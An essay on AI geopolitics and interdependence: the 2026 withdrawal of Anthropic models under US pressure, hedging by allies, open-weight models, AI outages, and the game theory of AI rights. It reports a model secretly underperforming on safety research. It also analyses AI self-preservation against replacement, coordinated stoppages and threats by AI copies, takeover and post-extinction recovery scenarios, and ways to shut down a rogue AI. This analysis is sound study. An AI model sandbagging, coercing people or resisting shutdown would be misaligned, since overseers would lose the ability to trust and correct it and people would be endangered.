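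Whether this was weaponized interdependence depends on who the target was. In *The Anthropic episode*, a response to European alarm, the law professor Christakis argues against reading the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally. The order supports him in one respect, because it demanded nothing from foreign governments. The pressure fell on Anthropic, which changed its product and offered the government more. American customers also lost the service, so the government had not managed to limit the damage to foreigners.

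The order probably also influenced companies that had not received it. On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners and said that the government had asked it to limit the launch. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wider release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that such requests are voluntary in name only, because companies have seen what can happen to one that refuses. A presidential order of 2 June had expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. In August the administration reportedly completed its "voluntary framework" for new models but did not publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists what outsiders still did not know in October, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing them with foreign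 governments.

### How other governments and companies hedged

Emerson expected the weaker party in a lopsided relationship to try to reduce its dependence on the other, and European politicians began to talk about doing so within days. The French president warned that governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. AI Frontiers reported that politicians as ideologically different as France's Gabriel Attal and the Netherlands' Geert Wilders amplified calls for European control over AI. Austria wanted the EU to explore hosting Anthropic, according to *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions* (Abdullahi, 2026). Servers in Vienna would not have solved the problem while Anthropic remained an American company, because the order applied to the company wherever its servers were.

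Woodward and Rogoyski compare the reaction to the history of satellite navigation. The United States used to degrade the civilian GPS signal and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe and China built their own systems, Galileo and BeiDou, at great expense, even though Europe had been a US ally for decades. The comparison makes it plausible that friendly countries will pay for a duplicate, but AI is harder to duplicate. A navigation satellite does much the same job for years, while the cost of training a leading model has been growing by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year.

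Existing plans are large but leave much of the dependence in place. The EU wants four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. Even five would have fewer chips than one American site, Colossus 2, which already has some 550,000. The EU would still import the chips. In one worldwide index of national AI projects, about 70 per cent involve a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. A government that builds its own data centre to escape American cloud companies often ends up depending on American chipmakers.

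A country can also bargain for access. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for a partnership that includes a five-gigawatt AI campus. This deal is closer to Hirschman's influence effect than the June withdrawal was, because the supplier got a political concession in return for continued supply. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) describes models, chips and data centres as new instruments of American influence and reports that the administration was keeping allies away from the most powerful models.

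Companies can hedge more cheaply by keeping a second supplier ready. CEPA claimed that European and Asian customers were now looking to less erratic sources. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* was more measured. It found that trust between European and American cyber specialists had held up after years of joint work, but that allies had begun to discuss how to manage without assured access. Both accounts describe intentions more than completed moves. The EU kept seeking the American product. Euronews published *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) on 10 September, and Europe would have had little reason to wait so long if it had an equal substitute.

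### Open-weight models as a way out

A model's weights are the numbers learned in training. When a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy without the developer's help. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the developer then loses control. An order to a developer in California or Beijing cannot stop a copy that is already running in a control room in Lisbon. If the staff there keep the copy off the internet, the developer also cannot monitor how they use it.

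Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, shows roughly what such a copy requires. It has 2.8 trillion weights. If each takes up half a byte, the model needs 1.4 terabytes of memory. A machine with eight 192-gigabyte AI chips could just hold it, and two such machines would leave enough memory for practical use. A large utility could afford that. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a whole country could run capable models for its government and critical infrastructure for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, far less than training a leading model would cost.

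How much a user gives up by running a downloaded model instead of a closed one depends on the task. British and American government testers gave Kimi K3 a simulated company network to break into, an attack of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models finished six or seven times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have seen the full difference. A utility forecasting demand may not care about the gap, but one defending its network against attackers with better models will. A downloaded copy also stays as it was when downloaded, which suits a dispatch system whose task changes slowly but is a growing weakness in cyber defence.

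The best open-weight models come from China, so using them to escape one dependence creates another. The Chinese government cannot recall a published model, but it could stop companies from publishing the next one. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that it might do so if someone used Chinese models to attack Chinese interests. Users would then have time to adjust, so this chokepoint is milder than a service that can be cut off overnight. Buyers also face a security risk, since they may find it hard to learn how a foreign developer trained a model and whether it has hidden flaws.

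A government can forbid its own companies to use or host an open model, so CEPA goes too far in arguing that no country can suddenly ban one. In July 2026 the American government was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. Companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta published a statement defending open weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic, which mainly sell closed models, argued the opposite in Washington. If the United States restricted Chinese models and persuaded its allies to do the same, decisions in Washington could cut off a European company from both its main supplier and its fallback. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise users to store the weights and own the computers to run them. These users would still be exposed to chip controls, but only when they wanted to expand or replace worn-out machines.

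### Could an AI system hold a chokepoint?

In all these cases, people decided on the cut-off. An AI system that operates a power grid could also shut it down, but it would still lack something it needs to hold a chokepoint of its own. Farrell and Newman's two conditions, which they wrote about governments, can be adapted to identify what is missing.

The first condition is legal authority over the hub or physical access to it. An AI system that dispatches power plants has a kind of physical access, since its commands turn equipment on and off, but only as long as the grid company lets it connect. Anthropic's classifiers are AI systems that operate a hub without having authority over it. They block some requests and pass others on, thousands of times a day, without human approval for each decision. Anthropic holds the chokepoint, under pressure from the state, because it decides what the classifiers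 should block. It replaced one of them within three weeks when the government objected.

For a government, the second condition is having agencies that can and will use the hub. An AI system would need an equivalent way to decide on a threat, carry it out and stop once the target gave in. The first difficulty is coordination. If one copy of a model stops work, the operator starts another, so a stoppage gives leverage only if the replacements stop as well.

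The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, treats AI systems and humanity as two sides that bargain with each other, which requires many separate systems to act together. Copies of one model might do this more easily than human strikers, who have to persuade colleagues with different debts, families and opinions. The copies start with the same weights, so if one has a goal that conflicts with its operator's, the others probably have it too. They might even reach the same decision without communicating, because each could work out what the others would do. Systems from different developers would have less in common, but they could still share an interest, such as avoiding replacement.

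But copies with the same weights don't always behave alike, because each receives different instructions and data. A copy considering a stoppage cannot easily tell whether the others have noticed the same opportunity. Operators can also record the messages that copies send each other.

A company that buys AI systems from three vendors may have less protection against refusals than it thinks, because the vendors may have built on one model or trained their models on similar material. Suppose a grid company has three AI systems, any of which could do the whole job, and each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing to work in some crisis. If the three are independent, the chance that all refuse is 0.1 per cent. If all three are built on the same model and always behave alike, it is 10 per cent.

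An AI system would also have to deny service selectively. SWIFT could disconnect the sanctioned Iranian banks and keep serving everyone else. The Commerce Department could not target its June order as narrowly, and the order annoyed American customers and allies. A dispatch system could technically black out one district and spare another, but it would have to work out who could grant its demand and avoid turning everyone else against it. It might also have to keep power flowing to the data centre it runs on.

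Credibility may be the hardest requirement for an AI system to meet. A target gives in to a threat only if it knows about the threat, believes it and expects relief after complying. A bank threatened by the US Treasury cannot remove the Treasury, but an operator threatened by its own AI system can disconnect the system, retrain it or call the vendor, and will probably do so before negotiating. The operator would also find it hard to believe the system's promise to behave after a concession, having just learned that it makes threats.

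An AI system could avoid these reactions by withholding its labour secretly, but it could not then extract concessions, because people would not know that it was withholding anything. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so, which is a mild form of withheld labour. Hidden withholding can still waste people's time or spoil a project.

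By these standards, no AI system today holds a chokepoint the way the United States holds dollar clearing, but the obstacles are not permanent. A system that could copy itself to computers outside its operator's control, or that ran a plant nobody else knew how to run, would be much harder to remove.

### Control that people hand over

An AI system might also gain power without threatening anyone. In its essay *Takeover Not Required*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, considers how people might willingly hand control to AI systems.

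A grid company could lose practical control of its network to an AI system through a series of sensible decisions, even if the system followed every instruction. At first, staff must approve every plan the system proposes. After a year in which they reject almost none, the company lets the system carry out routine plans alone and stops replacing engineers who retire. A competitor that automates faster has lower costs, so regulators ask why customers are paying for staff who only monitor the system. Eventually the company still has the legal right to switch the system off, but nobody on the night shift can run the grid without it.

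One reply is that owners, rival vendors and the law would keep humans in control of the chokepoints. An owner can change the passwords or cancel the contract, and a rival vendor would take over the work. Regulators can require human oversight, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems, and courts do not recognise an AI system as the owner of a power station. The events of June 2026 support this reply. A company switched off its two most powerful models within hours of a letter from a government department, at considerable cost to itself.

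But that was an easy test, because the models were three days old and customers could go back to the ones they had used the week before. The reply is weaker where an AI system has run a plant for years. Rival vendors help only if the operator has tested their products in advance and those products do not share the same fault. Competition provides alternatives to a bad system, but it also penalises a company that pays for manual backup. The law can give a person the right to press the switch, but that right is less useful the worse the consequences of pressing it, and the law alone cannot make those consequences bearable.

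Owners and regulators can address this while the change is still under way. A grid company could run one shift a month without its AI system and record what went wrong. A regulator could make such drills a condition of the operating licence, so that companies that keep trained staff would not lose business to those that let them go.

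## What do AI systems need from people, and whose losses would mount first?

A grid company that runs one shift a month without its AI system learns what it would lose if the system stopped. The AI system depends on people too, so if AI systems ever became a separate party, a break with people would hurt both sides. The outcome would depend partly on whose losses came first, as in the hypothetical contest between A and B.

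### What keeps a model running

A model's weights do nothing until chips run them. People supply most of what the chips need:

- Crews bring fuel to power stations and repair the lines. If the grid fails, a data centre switches to batteries for a few minutes and then to diesel generators. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, requires enough fuel on site for at least 12 hours, and many operators keep enough for a day or two.
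- Technicians replace failed chips, pumps and power supplies.
- Factories make the replacements. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, puts the working life of an AI chip at about five to seven years.
- Mines and workshops supply the factories and the grid. Chipmaking begins with very pure quartz from specialised mines, and a large new transformer for the grid can take more than two years to arrive.
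- Engineers know things that no manual contains, such as which settings keep a particular machine in a chip factory from ruining a batch. Much of this passes from one engineer to another through apprenticeship.

Losing electricity would affect a data centre within hours, but losing the supply of new chips would affect it only over years. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. It traced about 59 per cent of them to the AI chips and their memory. At that rate, roughly one chip in ten would develop a fault each year. Even if every fault destroyed a chip and nobody replaced it, 90 per cent of the chips would still work after one year and 59 per cent after five. Software also handled almost all of the restarts at Meta, so a data centre needs people less often than faults occur.

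### Self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI-testing organisation METR, proposed a test for when AI would need none of this help in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026. AI systems would count as self-sufficient if they could go on making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

AI systems would first have to keep themselves running, which means repairing power plants, chips and the buildings that house them. They would also have to grow. At first they could fit more copies onto the same chips by making their software more efficient, but that would eventually stop working. They would then have to mine quartz, turn it into wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. Over longer periods they would need to replace exhausted materials and protect themselves from their own pollution and from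 solar storms.

Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency depends on both what AI can do and what people have let it do. A model that could run every machine in a power station would not be self-sufficient if people still did the repairs. She expects adoption to catch up with capability quickly, because AI companies and their suppliers would save time and money by automating. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

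Today's machines are a long way from this point. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses "adequacy" to mean the point at which machines in a sector can first produce anything at all without people. No major sector has reached it. If nobody could do farm work, output would fall by 100 per cent, because tractors do not plough fields on their own. If farmers lost their machinery instead, Cotra thinks yields would probably fall by well over 90 per cent. The two losses add up to more than 100 per cent because farmers and machinery make each other more productive. For the same reason, people and AI systems could both be very vulnerable to a break between them, so a long list of things AI needs from people does not prove that people would manage better alone.

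### Cotra and Lee on robots, repair and know-how

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation published by the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee explain why they disagree about when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within 10 years and possible within five. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median forecast is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it will never happen.

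Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about what holds robots back. Manufacturers already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, perhaps tens of thousands, but the robots are not very useful. Cotra suspects the problem is mostly software, as it was with self-driving cars. If so, better AI would make existing robots much more useful. Lee blames the hardware. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking up a delicate object requires exactly the right force, and no robot hand matches a human hand's sense of touch and fine movement. He concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most jobs if people redesigned other machines around them, for example with bigger knobs.

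Lee's argument about repair is harder to answer. People can work for decades and recover from minor injuries like a cut finger, but a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is useless to most businesses, however well it moves. His example is Starship, whose small robots deliver lunches along pavements. They seemed to work well when he saw them six years earlier, and he expected them to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. He suspects that maintenance costs and thin profit margins are to blame.

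Lee and Cotra disagree less about how fast robot production could grow than their forecasts suggest. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots. Cotra asks whether he would extrapolate if production doubled every year. At that rate, annual production would rise from 10,000 to about 10 million in ten years, by which time manufacturers would have made about 20 million robots in total. The total would pass 100 million three years later. Lee accepts that such growth is fairly predictable once it has begun, but he doubts that it has begun, because today's robots are not good or durable enough to count.

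Know-how is the other obstacle. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on workers' unwritten knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that more capable systems could learn what they lack by reading, experimenting and making mistakes. Lee is less sure about the profit, because a chip factory has already automated most of its routine work. Replacing the remaining staff would save their wages but might not produce many more chips. Cotra answers that AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make, so anything that helps it build factories faster would be very profitable.

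The record so far favors Lee's view, since delivery robots and driverless taxis both spread more slowly than their early performance suggested. But human engineers developed those machines. Cotra expects AI to take over AI research first, and the resulting systems to learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. If she is right, past delays are a weaker guide to future ones. She also allows for a route without humanoid robots, in which very capable AI systems direct laboratory work that produces tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee does not rule this out, but thinks it could take decades.

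Cotra and Lee mostly agree on what to watch over the next two or three years. Cotra wants graphs of how well robot hands work and how many humanoid robots companies make. Lee would add their price and how easy they are to repair. He expects specialised machines to do 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs while people do the rest, so a boom in humanoid robots would be the clearest sign that he was wrong.

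### Keeping a small human workforce

An AI system might not need to be fully independent of people. Cotra describes a weaker milestone, at which millions of robots do most of the physical work and perhaps a thousand people do the rest. These people would need no special training, because they would wear cameras and earpieces and an AI system would tell them what to do.

Lee agrees that AI could run a society this way a decade or more before robots could replace people, if people put up with it. But he thinks it would take tens of millions of workers, because the jobs are so spread out. If a machine at a mine in Chile needs a person for 1 per cent of its work, that person has to be in Chile. Workers would also have to be on site for logging, climbing telephone poles and crawling under buildings to connect cables.

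Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people. She wants researchers to map the whole chain of production and track how the number falls, because the danger changes with it. An AI system could not easily threaten or persuade that many people in dozens of countries. If it needed only a few hundred, it might find enough who were willing to help.

A smaller workforce could also refuse more easily. Ten million workers would struggle to organise a strike against AI systems, and most of them would not know that their work supported any. A thousand people who all knew what their work supported could stop together, as long as nobody could replace them. Needing fewer workers therefore reduces people's protection only if the AI systems can choose whom to use or can coerce the workers they have.

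### Would an AI that killed everyone doom itself?

AI Impacts argues that an AI system would need people to keep running, at least in a world like today's. If a powerful system killed everyone at once, as some writers on AI risk imagine, the power grid would lose its operators and the chip factories would lose their engineers. The AI would eventually fail along with the machines it ran on.

AI Impacts argues that even such a capable system would have to practise the work before it could be sure it had learned to do it without people, and that people would notice an AI practising chip manufacture or grid repair much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. The AI could instead persuade or enslave people with the right skills, but it would need a great many of them, and they live all over the world. The argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals and therefore a reason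 to survive. AI Impacts admits that an AI without such goals might not care about dooming itself, but adds that such an AI would also have less reason to seek power.

A commenter on the AI Impacts post complained that it contained no attempt to solve the problem from the AI's side and so left out partial solutions. The commenter suggested asking what the finance chief of a medium-sized technology company could do to help an AI keep running without people. Such an executive could order solar panels, spare parts and robots for years without alarming anyone.

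Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has described how an AI might recover from almost nothing after everyone has died. In his scenario, one AI with the abilities of a brilliant scientist runs on a single chip connected to a solar panel and controls two simple robots. The robots build more robots from scrap and collect chips and panels from empty houses and data centres, and each new pair of chip and panel runs another copy of the AI. Solar panels last for about 30 years, and Byrnes thinks well-kept chips could last for decades, so the copies would have time to work out how to make new ones. They could use a chipmaking method that is too slow for today's market but whose machines are much easier to build, and compensate by running enormous numbers of them.

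One critic objected that the grid would collapse within days, but then realised that Byrnes's AI did not use the grid and agreed that a slow recovery was possible. The assumption that such an AI could run on one chip is more doubtful. A large data-centre chip draws about 700 watts continuously, while a typical 400-watt household solar panel averages about 70 watts after allowing for night and cloud. One chip would therefore need about ten panels, plus batteries. The best open-weight models of 2026 need at least eight chips, and a machine of that size would need about 140 panels. Solar farms have far more than that, but somebody or something would have to disconnect them from the failed grid and wire them to the chips.

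AI Impacts and Byrnes can both be largely right. With today's technology, killing everyone would shut down nearly all AI systems within days, so a system that aimed to keep its present size and influence would have a strong reason not to do it. A more efficient system that was willing to start again from a few machines would have less reason to hold back. It would still depend on people enough to lose a lot by suddenly attacking them, but it could survive.

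### What AI outages have cost so far

People have already lost AI services many times, though never for long. In the best-known early case, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in April 2023 over privacy concerns. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used public records from the code-sharing site GitHub to compare programmers in Italy with others in Austria and France. Among programmers in Italy who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a new software version fell by about half for two working days and then recovered.

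The effect was small in absolute terms because releases are rare. On an average day only 2.4 per cent of these programmers made one, and the ban reduced this by 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of their activity showed no clear change, and neither did any measure for programmers who listed no organisation. Searches for tools that get around internet blocks rose, and Kreitmeir and Raschky think programmers lost time mainly by setting these tools up. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes that GitHub Copilot, another AI coding tool, remained available throughout.

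Later findings on who gains from AI in programming are mixed. *Beyond Code* (2025) found that the productivity of Italian open-source developers fell significantly during the ban and returned to its old level afterwards. But *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports a natural experiment in which less experienced developers produced more and better work without AI, apparently because they had been using it badly.

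Investors also traded less when they lost access to ChatGPT in 2023. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that share trading fell by roughly 10 per cent during eight outages in American trading hours, which lasted about two hours on average. *Generative AI and the stock market*, an article by Chong from the researchers' university, reports that the fall began only about 30 minutes into an outage, which suggests that investors used ChatGPT to digest news rather than to place orders. The effect was larger for professional investors than for private ones. In slides from 2026, Xiaoxue He estimates that private investors' trading fell by 5.6 per cent during ChatGPT outages.

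The most detailed recent evidence comes from *AIDA* (Wu 2026), a register of 5,868 failures at 30 providers of AI and related services since January 2025. In about one hour out of seven, at least one of 17 AI developers had a failure that affected programmers and lasted between one hour and a day. Wu matched these failures to the public records of Ethereum, a blockchain on which automated programs trade against each other. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of traders releasing new trading programs fell to 67 per cent of its usual level. It was 82 per cent the next day and 66 per cent the day after. On the fourth day it apparently rebounded to 123 per cent, but that figure is too uncertain to rely on. Over the four days, releases were about 15 per cent below their usual level.

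Programs that were already running traded as usual. They make decisions in milliseconds, while a large language model takes seconds to answer, so their owners use AI to write the programs but not to run them. If a model stops working, the code it wrote last month still runs. AI-operated infrastructure lacks this protection, and none of these studies measured a failure there.

Longer outages might reveal a deeper dependence. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which ten heavy users in South Korea worked without language models for four days. They took longer over their work, accepted lower standards, and postponed or abandoned some tasks. A junior developer said they could not "even catch a bug", and a student said they would have refused to take part if a coding assignment had been due that week. Some also found they understood their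 work better and felt more pride in it. The participants were all volunteers, mostly students in their twenties, and too few to show how a typical workplace would cope. Still, their difficulties suggest why a long outage could cause greater losses per day than a short one.

*Cognitive Debt* (2026) expresses this idea as a formula. The extra output a worker loses in an outage is κ × z × b, where b is the gap between what the job demands and what the worker can do unaided, z is the severity of the outage, and κ sets how strongly the gap matters. If the gap doubles, so does this loss. The formula is a theoretical assumption, not a measurement. AI use also does not always widen the gap. Wu cites research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues on customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months. The agents kept their faster pace when the assistant failed, apparently because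 they had learned from it.

Reports of failures are growing as more people use AI services. According to ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, users of Anthropic's Claude filed 314,996 problem reports on one tracking site in the first three months of 2026, up from almost none in early 2025. These reports measure how many people noticed a failure, but not how much they lost because of it.

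### Three ways to break off

Suppose AI already ran many power, water and transport systems but still needed people for repairs, and then people and AI systems stopped supporting each other. The losses would depend heavily on what stopped. In the first case, all AI systems stop working, but people keep the plants and the grid. In the second, people cut off power to data centres and nothing else. In the third, the grid and the supply chains that both sides rely on collapse. The table gives rough estimates based on reasoning, since nothing like this has happened.

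| What happens, and to whom | After an hour | After a day | After a month | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI stops: people | Blackouts where staff cannot take over | Staff restart most plants, and backlogs grow | Older software and manual work fill many gaps | Mostly adjusted, at higher cost |
| AI stops: AI systems | No loss | Operators begin to retrain or replace them | Many replaced | Most replaced |
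| Data centres lose power: people | Little change while generators run | AI and some other online services fail | Slow, expensive workarounds | Adjusted, but poorer |
| Data centres lose power: AI systems | Running on generators | Many have stopped | Stored | Stored and out of date |
| Both collapse: people | Traffic lights, lifts and many phones fail | Water and fuel run short | Hunger, disease and many deaths | Catastrophic losses |
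| Both collapse: AI systems | Running on generators | Many have stopped | A few run on their own power | A few survive, and idle equipment decays |

If AI systems stop working but people still have the physical equipment, people's worst losses will probably come early. A grid that no one on duty can run without its AI system can fail within seconds, while a company that loses a writing tool might hardly notice. The damage should then shrink as staff take over. Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity on 28 April 2025, for reasons unrelated to AI, and had most of it back by the next morning. They had working power stations and people who knew how to restart them, and a company that had let those people go could take far longer to recover.

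People can choose when to cut power to data centres, so they can prepare. The same buildings often hold ordinary online services as well as AI, so people could first move hospitals and banks to other computers. An AI system with warning could prepare too, for example by copying itself elsewhere. Generators would delay the effect by half a day to a few days unless someone also stopped the fuel deliveries. After that, the AI systems in those buildings could do nothing, while people would still have light, water and food.

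The third case would be far worse for people. In February 2021, a winter storm in Texas cut off power to about 4.5 million homes and businesses, some of them for days. About half the state's people had to boil their water or had none, and officials counted 246 deaths, mostly from cold. After Hurricane Maria in 2017, Puerto Rico took about 11 months to restore electricity to everyone. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that 2,975 more people than expected died in roughly the first five months, though the storm did much damage besides cutting off power. Both places received help from outside, which would not be available in a worldwide collapse.

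Stocks of essentials would give people some time. The EU encourages households to keep enough supplies for at least 72 hours. The main accreditor of American hospitals asks them to plan for 96 hours without outside help, although it does not require them to store that much fuel. The UN food agency estimates that the world's cereal stocks equal roughly 30 per cent of a year's consumption, enough for about three and a half months. But countries hold very unequal shares of the grain, and people in a city without trucks or trains could go hungry long before the world's stocks ran out.

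In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025), a researcher at the American policy institute RAND, warns that switching off the internet to counter a rogue AI would, without preparation, cause massive economic harm and significant harm to human well-being. Finance, traffic control, public safety and the industrial controls of critical infrastructure all rely on the internet, and people would have to organise their response to the AI without it. Using electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions to disable electronics would do even more damage, especially to the grid, and could start a nuclear war. Vermeer gives no figures for these losses, but suggests that cutting power to a group of data centres or a region would probably do less collateral damage than the pulses.

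Wherever a plant cannot run without AI, though, cutting power to the data centres would bring on part of the third case as well.

### Does a stored model lose anything by waiting?

In the third case, many data centres would run out of fuel before a well-prepared hospital did. However, a model that loses power for a month can restart with exactly the same weights, while a person without water suffers lasting harm within about three days. If that is right, AI systems could survive a long break that would kill millions of people. This argument is based on how models work, and nobody has tested it in a conflict.

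Tape can keep data for about 30 years, and a copy on tape is as good as the original. But the industry standard for data-centre solid-state drives requires a worn drive to keep its data for only three months without power at 40 degrees Celsius. A model with several well-kept copies would still lose very little in a year, although it might lose unfinished work and whatever it had stored about its current tasks.

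The larger danger to a stored model is that people may replace it, so it can wait without much loss only if they don't. Developers release new models every few months, so customers might not want last year's model back. Fable 5 returned within three weeks of the June 2026 withdrawal, but after a year its users would have moved to another model. People could also use that time to train a replacement without the goals that caused the conflict, and then delete the old model.

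A stored model also cannot restart itself. It has low sensitivity but may be extremely vulnerable, because it depends completely on people to turn it back on. An AI system with working copies elsewhere, or with robots that could reach a generator, would be much less vulnerable. Without either, a stored model's ability to wait gives it no leverage over people who are content to leave it off.

Whether an AI system loses anything by being switched off depends on its goals. If its only goal were to finish a task today, an hour's shutdown might make it fail completely. If its goal were to influence the next century, it would lose little from a month's shutdown but a great deal if people deleted it. If its goals gave no weight to its own future, it would lose nothing by its own standards, so threatening to switch it off would not change its behaviour, though switching it off would still stop it.

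Humanity as a whole would survive a month without electricity, but the people who died could not be brought back, and governments would be under intense pressure to concede almost anything to restore supplies. An AI system that could keep the power off for a week, and keep itself running or get itself restarted afterwards, would therefore have a powerful threat even if people would win a longer contest. Manually controlled water pumps with a few weeks of fuel would weaken that threat more than another data centre would, because they would protect people during the days when delay is most dangerous.

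## Could trade keep people and AI systems at peace?

Backup water pumps would make an attack on people less effective, but they would not give an AI system a reason to want peace. Trade might give it one. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2026), Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein argue that people would be safer if capable AI systems could make contracts, own property and sue those who damage them, as corporations already can. Their argument rests on a series of simple games in which trade changes what each side gains by attacking. It does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious or deserve rights.

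The AI systems in these games do not exist yet. They have goals that conflict with people's, can anticipate how people will react, and are roughly as capable as humans. Rights would make little difference to a much weaker system, which people could switch off, or to a much stronger one, which could defeat people with almost no losses.

### Why both sides attack in the default game

Under present law, an AI system is its developer's property. If a system shares 40 per cent of its developer's goals, the developer has good reason to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent. The first system has good reason to resist, because it cannot pursue its goals once it is switched off.

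Salib and Goldstein reduce this conflict to two moves: attacking the other side or leaving it alone. Attacking means stopping the other side from pursuing its goals, preferably for good, since a surviving opponent could strike back. For people, this includes shutting AI systems down, retraining them or controlling them completely. The table lists people's payoff first.

| | AI systems attack | AI systems leave people alone |
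|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| People leave AI systems alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If the AI systems attack, people get a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If the AI systems hold back, people get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for people either way, and the same is true for the AI systems. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening to punish AI systems would not help, because a system that already expects people to delete it has nothing more to lose.

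The exact numbers are arbitrary, but the result depends on the assumption that a surprise attack has a high payoff. If the expected payoff for attacking alone were below 3,000, two sides at peace would have no reason to attack. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might describe the situation, and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. The game is therefore a demanding test for a remedy, but weak evidence that conflict is the default.

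### Why a promise not to harm AI systems can fail

One possible remedy is a law against deleting or reprogramming AI systems without good cause. Developers could still make the systems work almost entirely for human purposes. In the model, when people exploit AI systems and the systems obey, the law reduces what people get from 5,000 to 3,500 and raises what the systems get from 0 to 1,500. The systems then do better by obeying than by fighting, which would get them 1,000. People still do better by exploiting the systems than by leaving them alone, which would get people 3,000.

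This works only if the total to share is above 4,000, because the AI systems need more than 1,000 and people need more than 3,000. Salib and Goldstein show that if a lone attack brings 3,999 instead of 5,000, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but no transfer can satisfy both sides. If people gave up 1,100, they would keep 2,899 and would do better to leave the AI systems alone. But if people did that, the AI systems would do better to attack, for 3,999.

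Even with the original numbers, AI systems would have a reason to attack if people became kinder and stopped exploiting them. The promise also leaves people 1,500 worse off for as long as they keep it, so AI systems would have reason to doubt that it would last.

### How contracts change the game

A contract between people and AI systems not to attack each other would be worthless, because a successful attacker would leave nobody to sue it and no court to hear the case. Courts can enforce smaller bargains, such as an AI system designing a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. At present, though, the AI system could not sue if the buyer withheld the computing time, and its owner could take whatever it earned. It would therefore need both contract and property rights. It would also need protection from deliberate damage, since otherwise a buyer could threaten it instead of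 offering it something in return.

In Salib and Goldstein's model, each completed bargain gives both sides 3, which is tiny compared with the 5,000 from a successful attack. But the two sides can trade again and again, while an attack ends trade for good. After 1,667 bargains each side has earned 5,001, and the game looks like this:

| | AI systems attack | AI systems trade |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
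| People trade | 0 / 5,000 | Over 5,000 each |

Each side now does best by trading if it expects the other to trade, but it still does best by attacking if it expects an attack, because 1,000 is better than nothing. Peace and war are therefore both stable. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together, but may each settle for a hare out of fear that the other will.

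Salib and Goldstein expect the larger gains from trade to draw people and AI systems towards peace, but they do not claim that rights would guarantee it. They also recommend granting the rights early, while people could still exploit AI systems safely, because giving up that advantage would show that people were serious about cooperating.

The gains from trade have to be well above 5,000 before trading is the safer choice. Suppose one side thinks the other is equally likely to attack or to trade. Attacking would bring it 3,000 on average, the midpoint of 1,000 and 5,000. Trading brings nothing if the other side attacks, so peace must be worth more than 6,000, or 2,000 bargains, for trading to have the higher expected return.

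More bargains may not be enough either. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means counting later gains for less, and write that including it would generally just mean that more rounds were needed. But if each bargain is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, the total can never exceed 3,000, however long trade continues. It can pass 5,000 only if the decline is smaller than 0.06 per cent per bargain. The expected total is also 3,000 if there is instead a 0.1 per cent chance after each bargain that trade will end for good.

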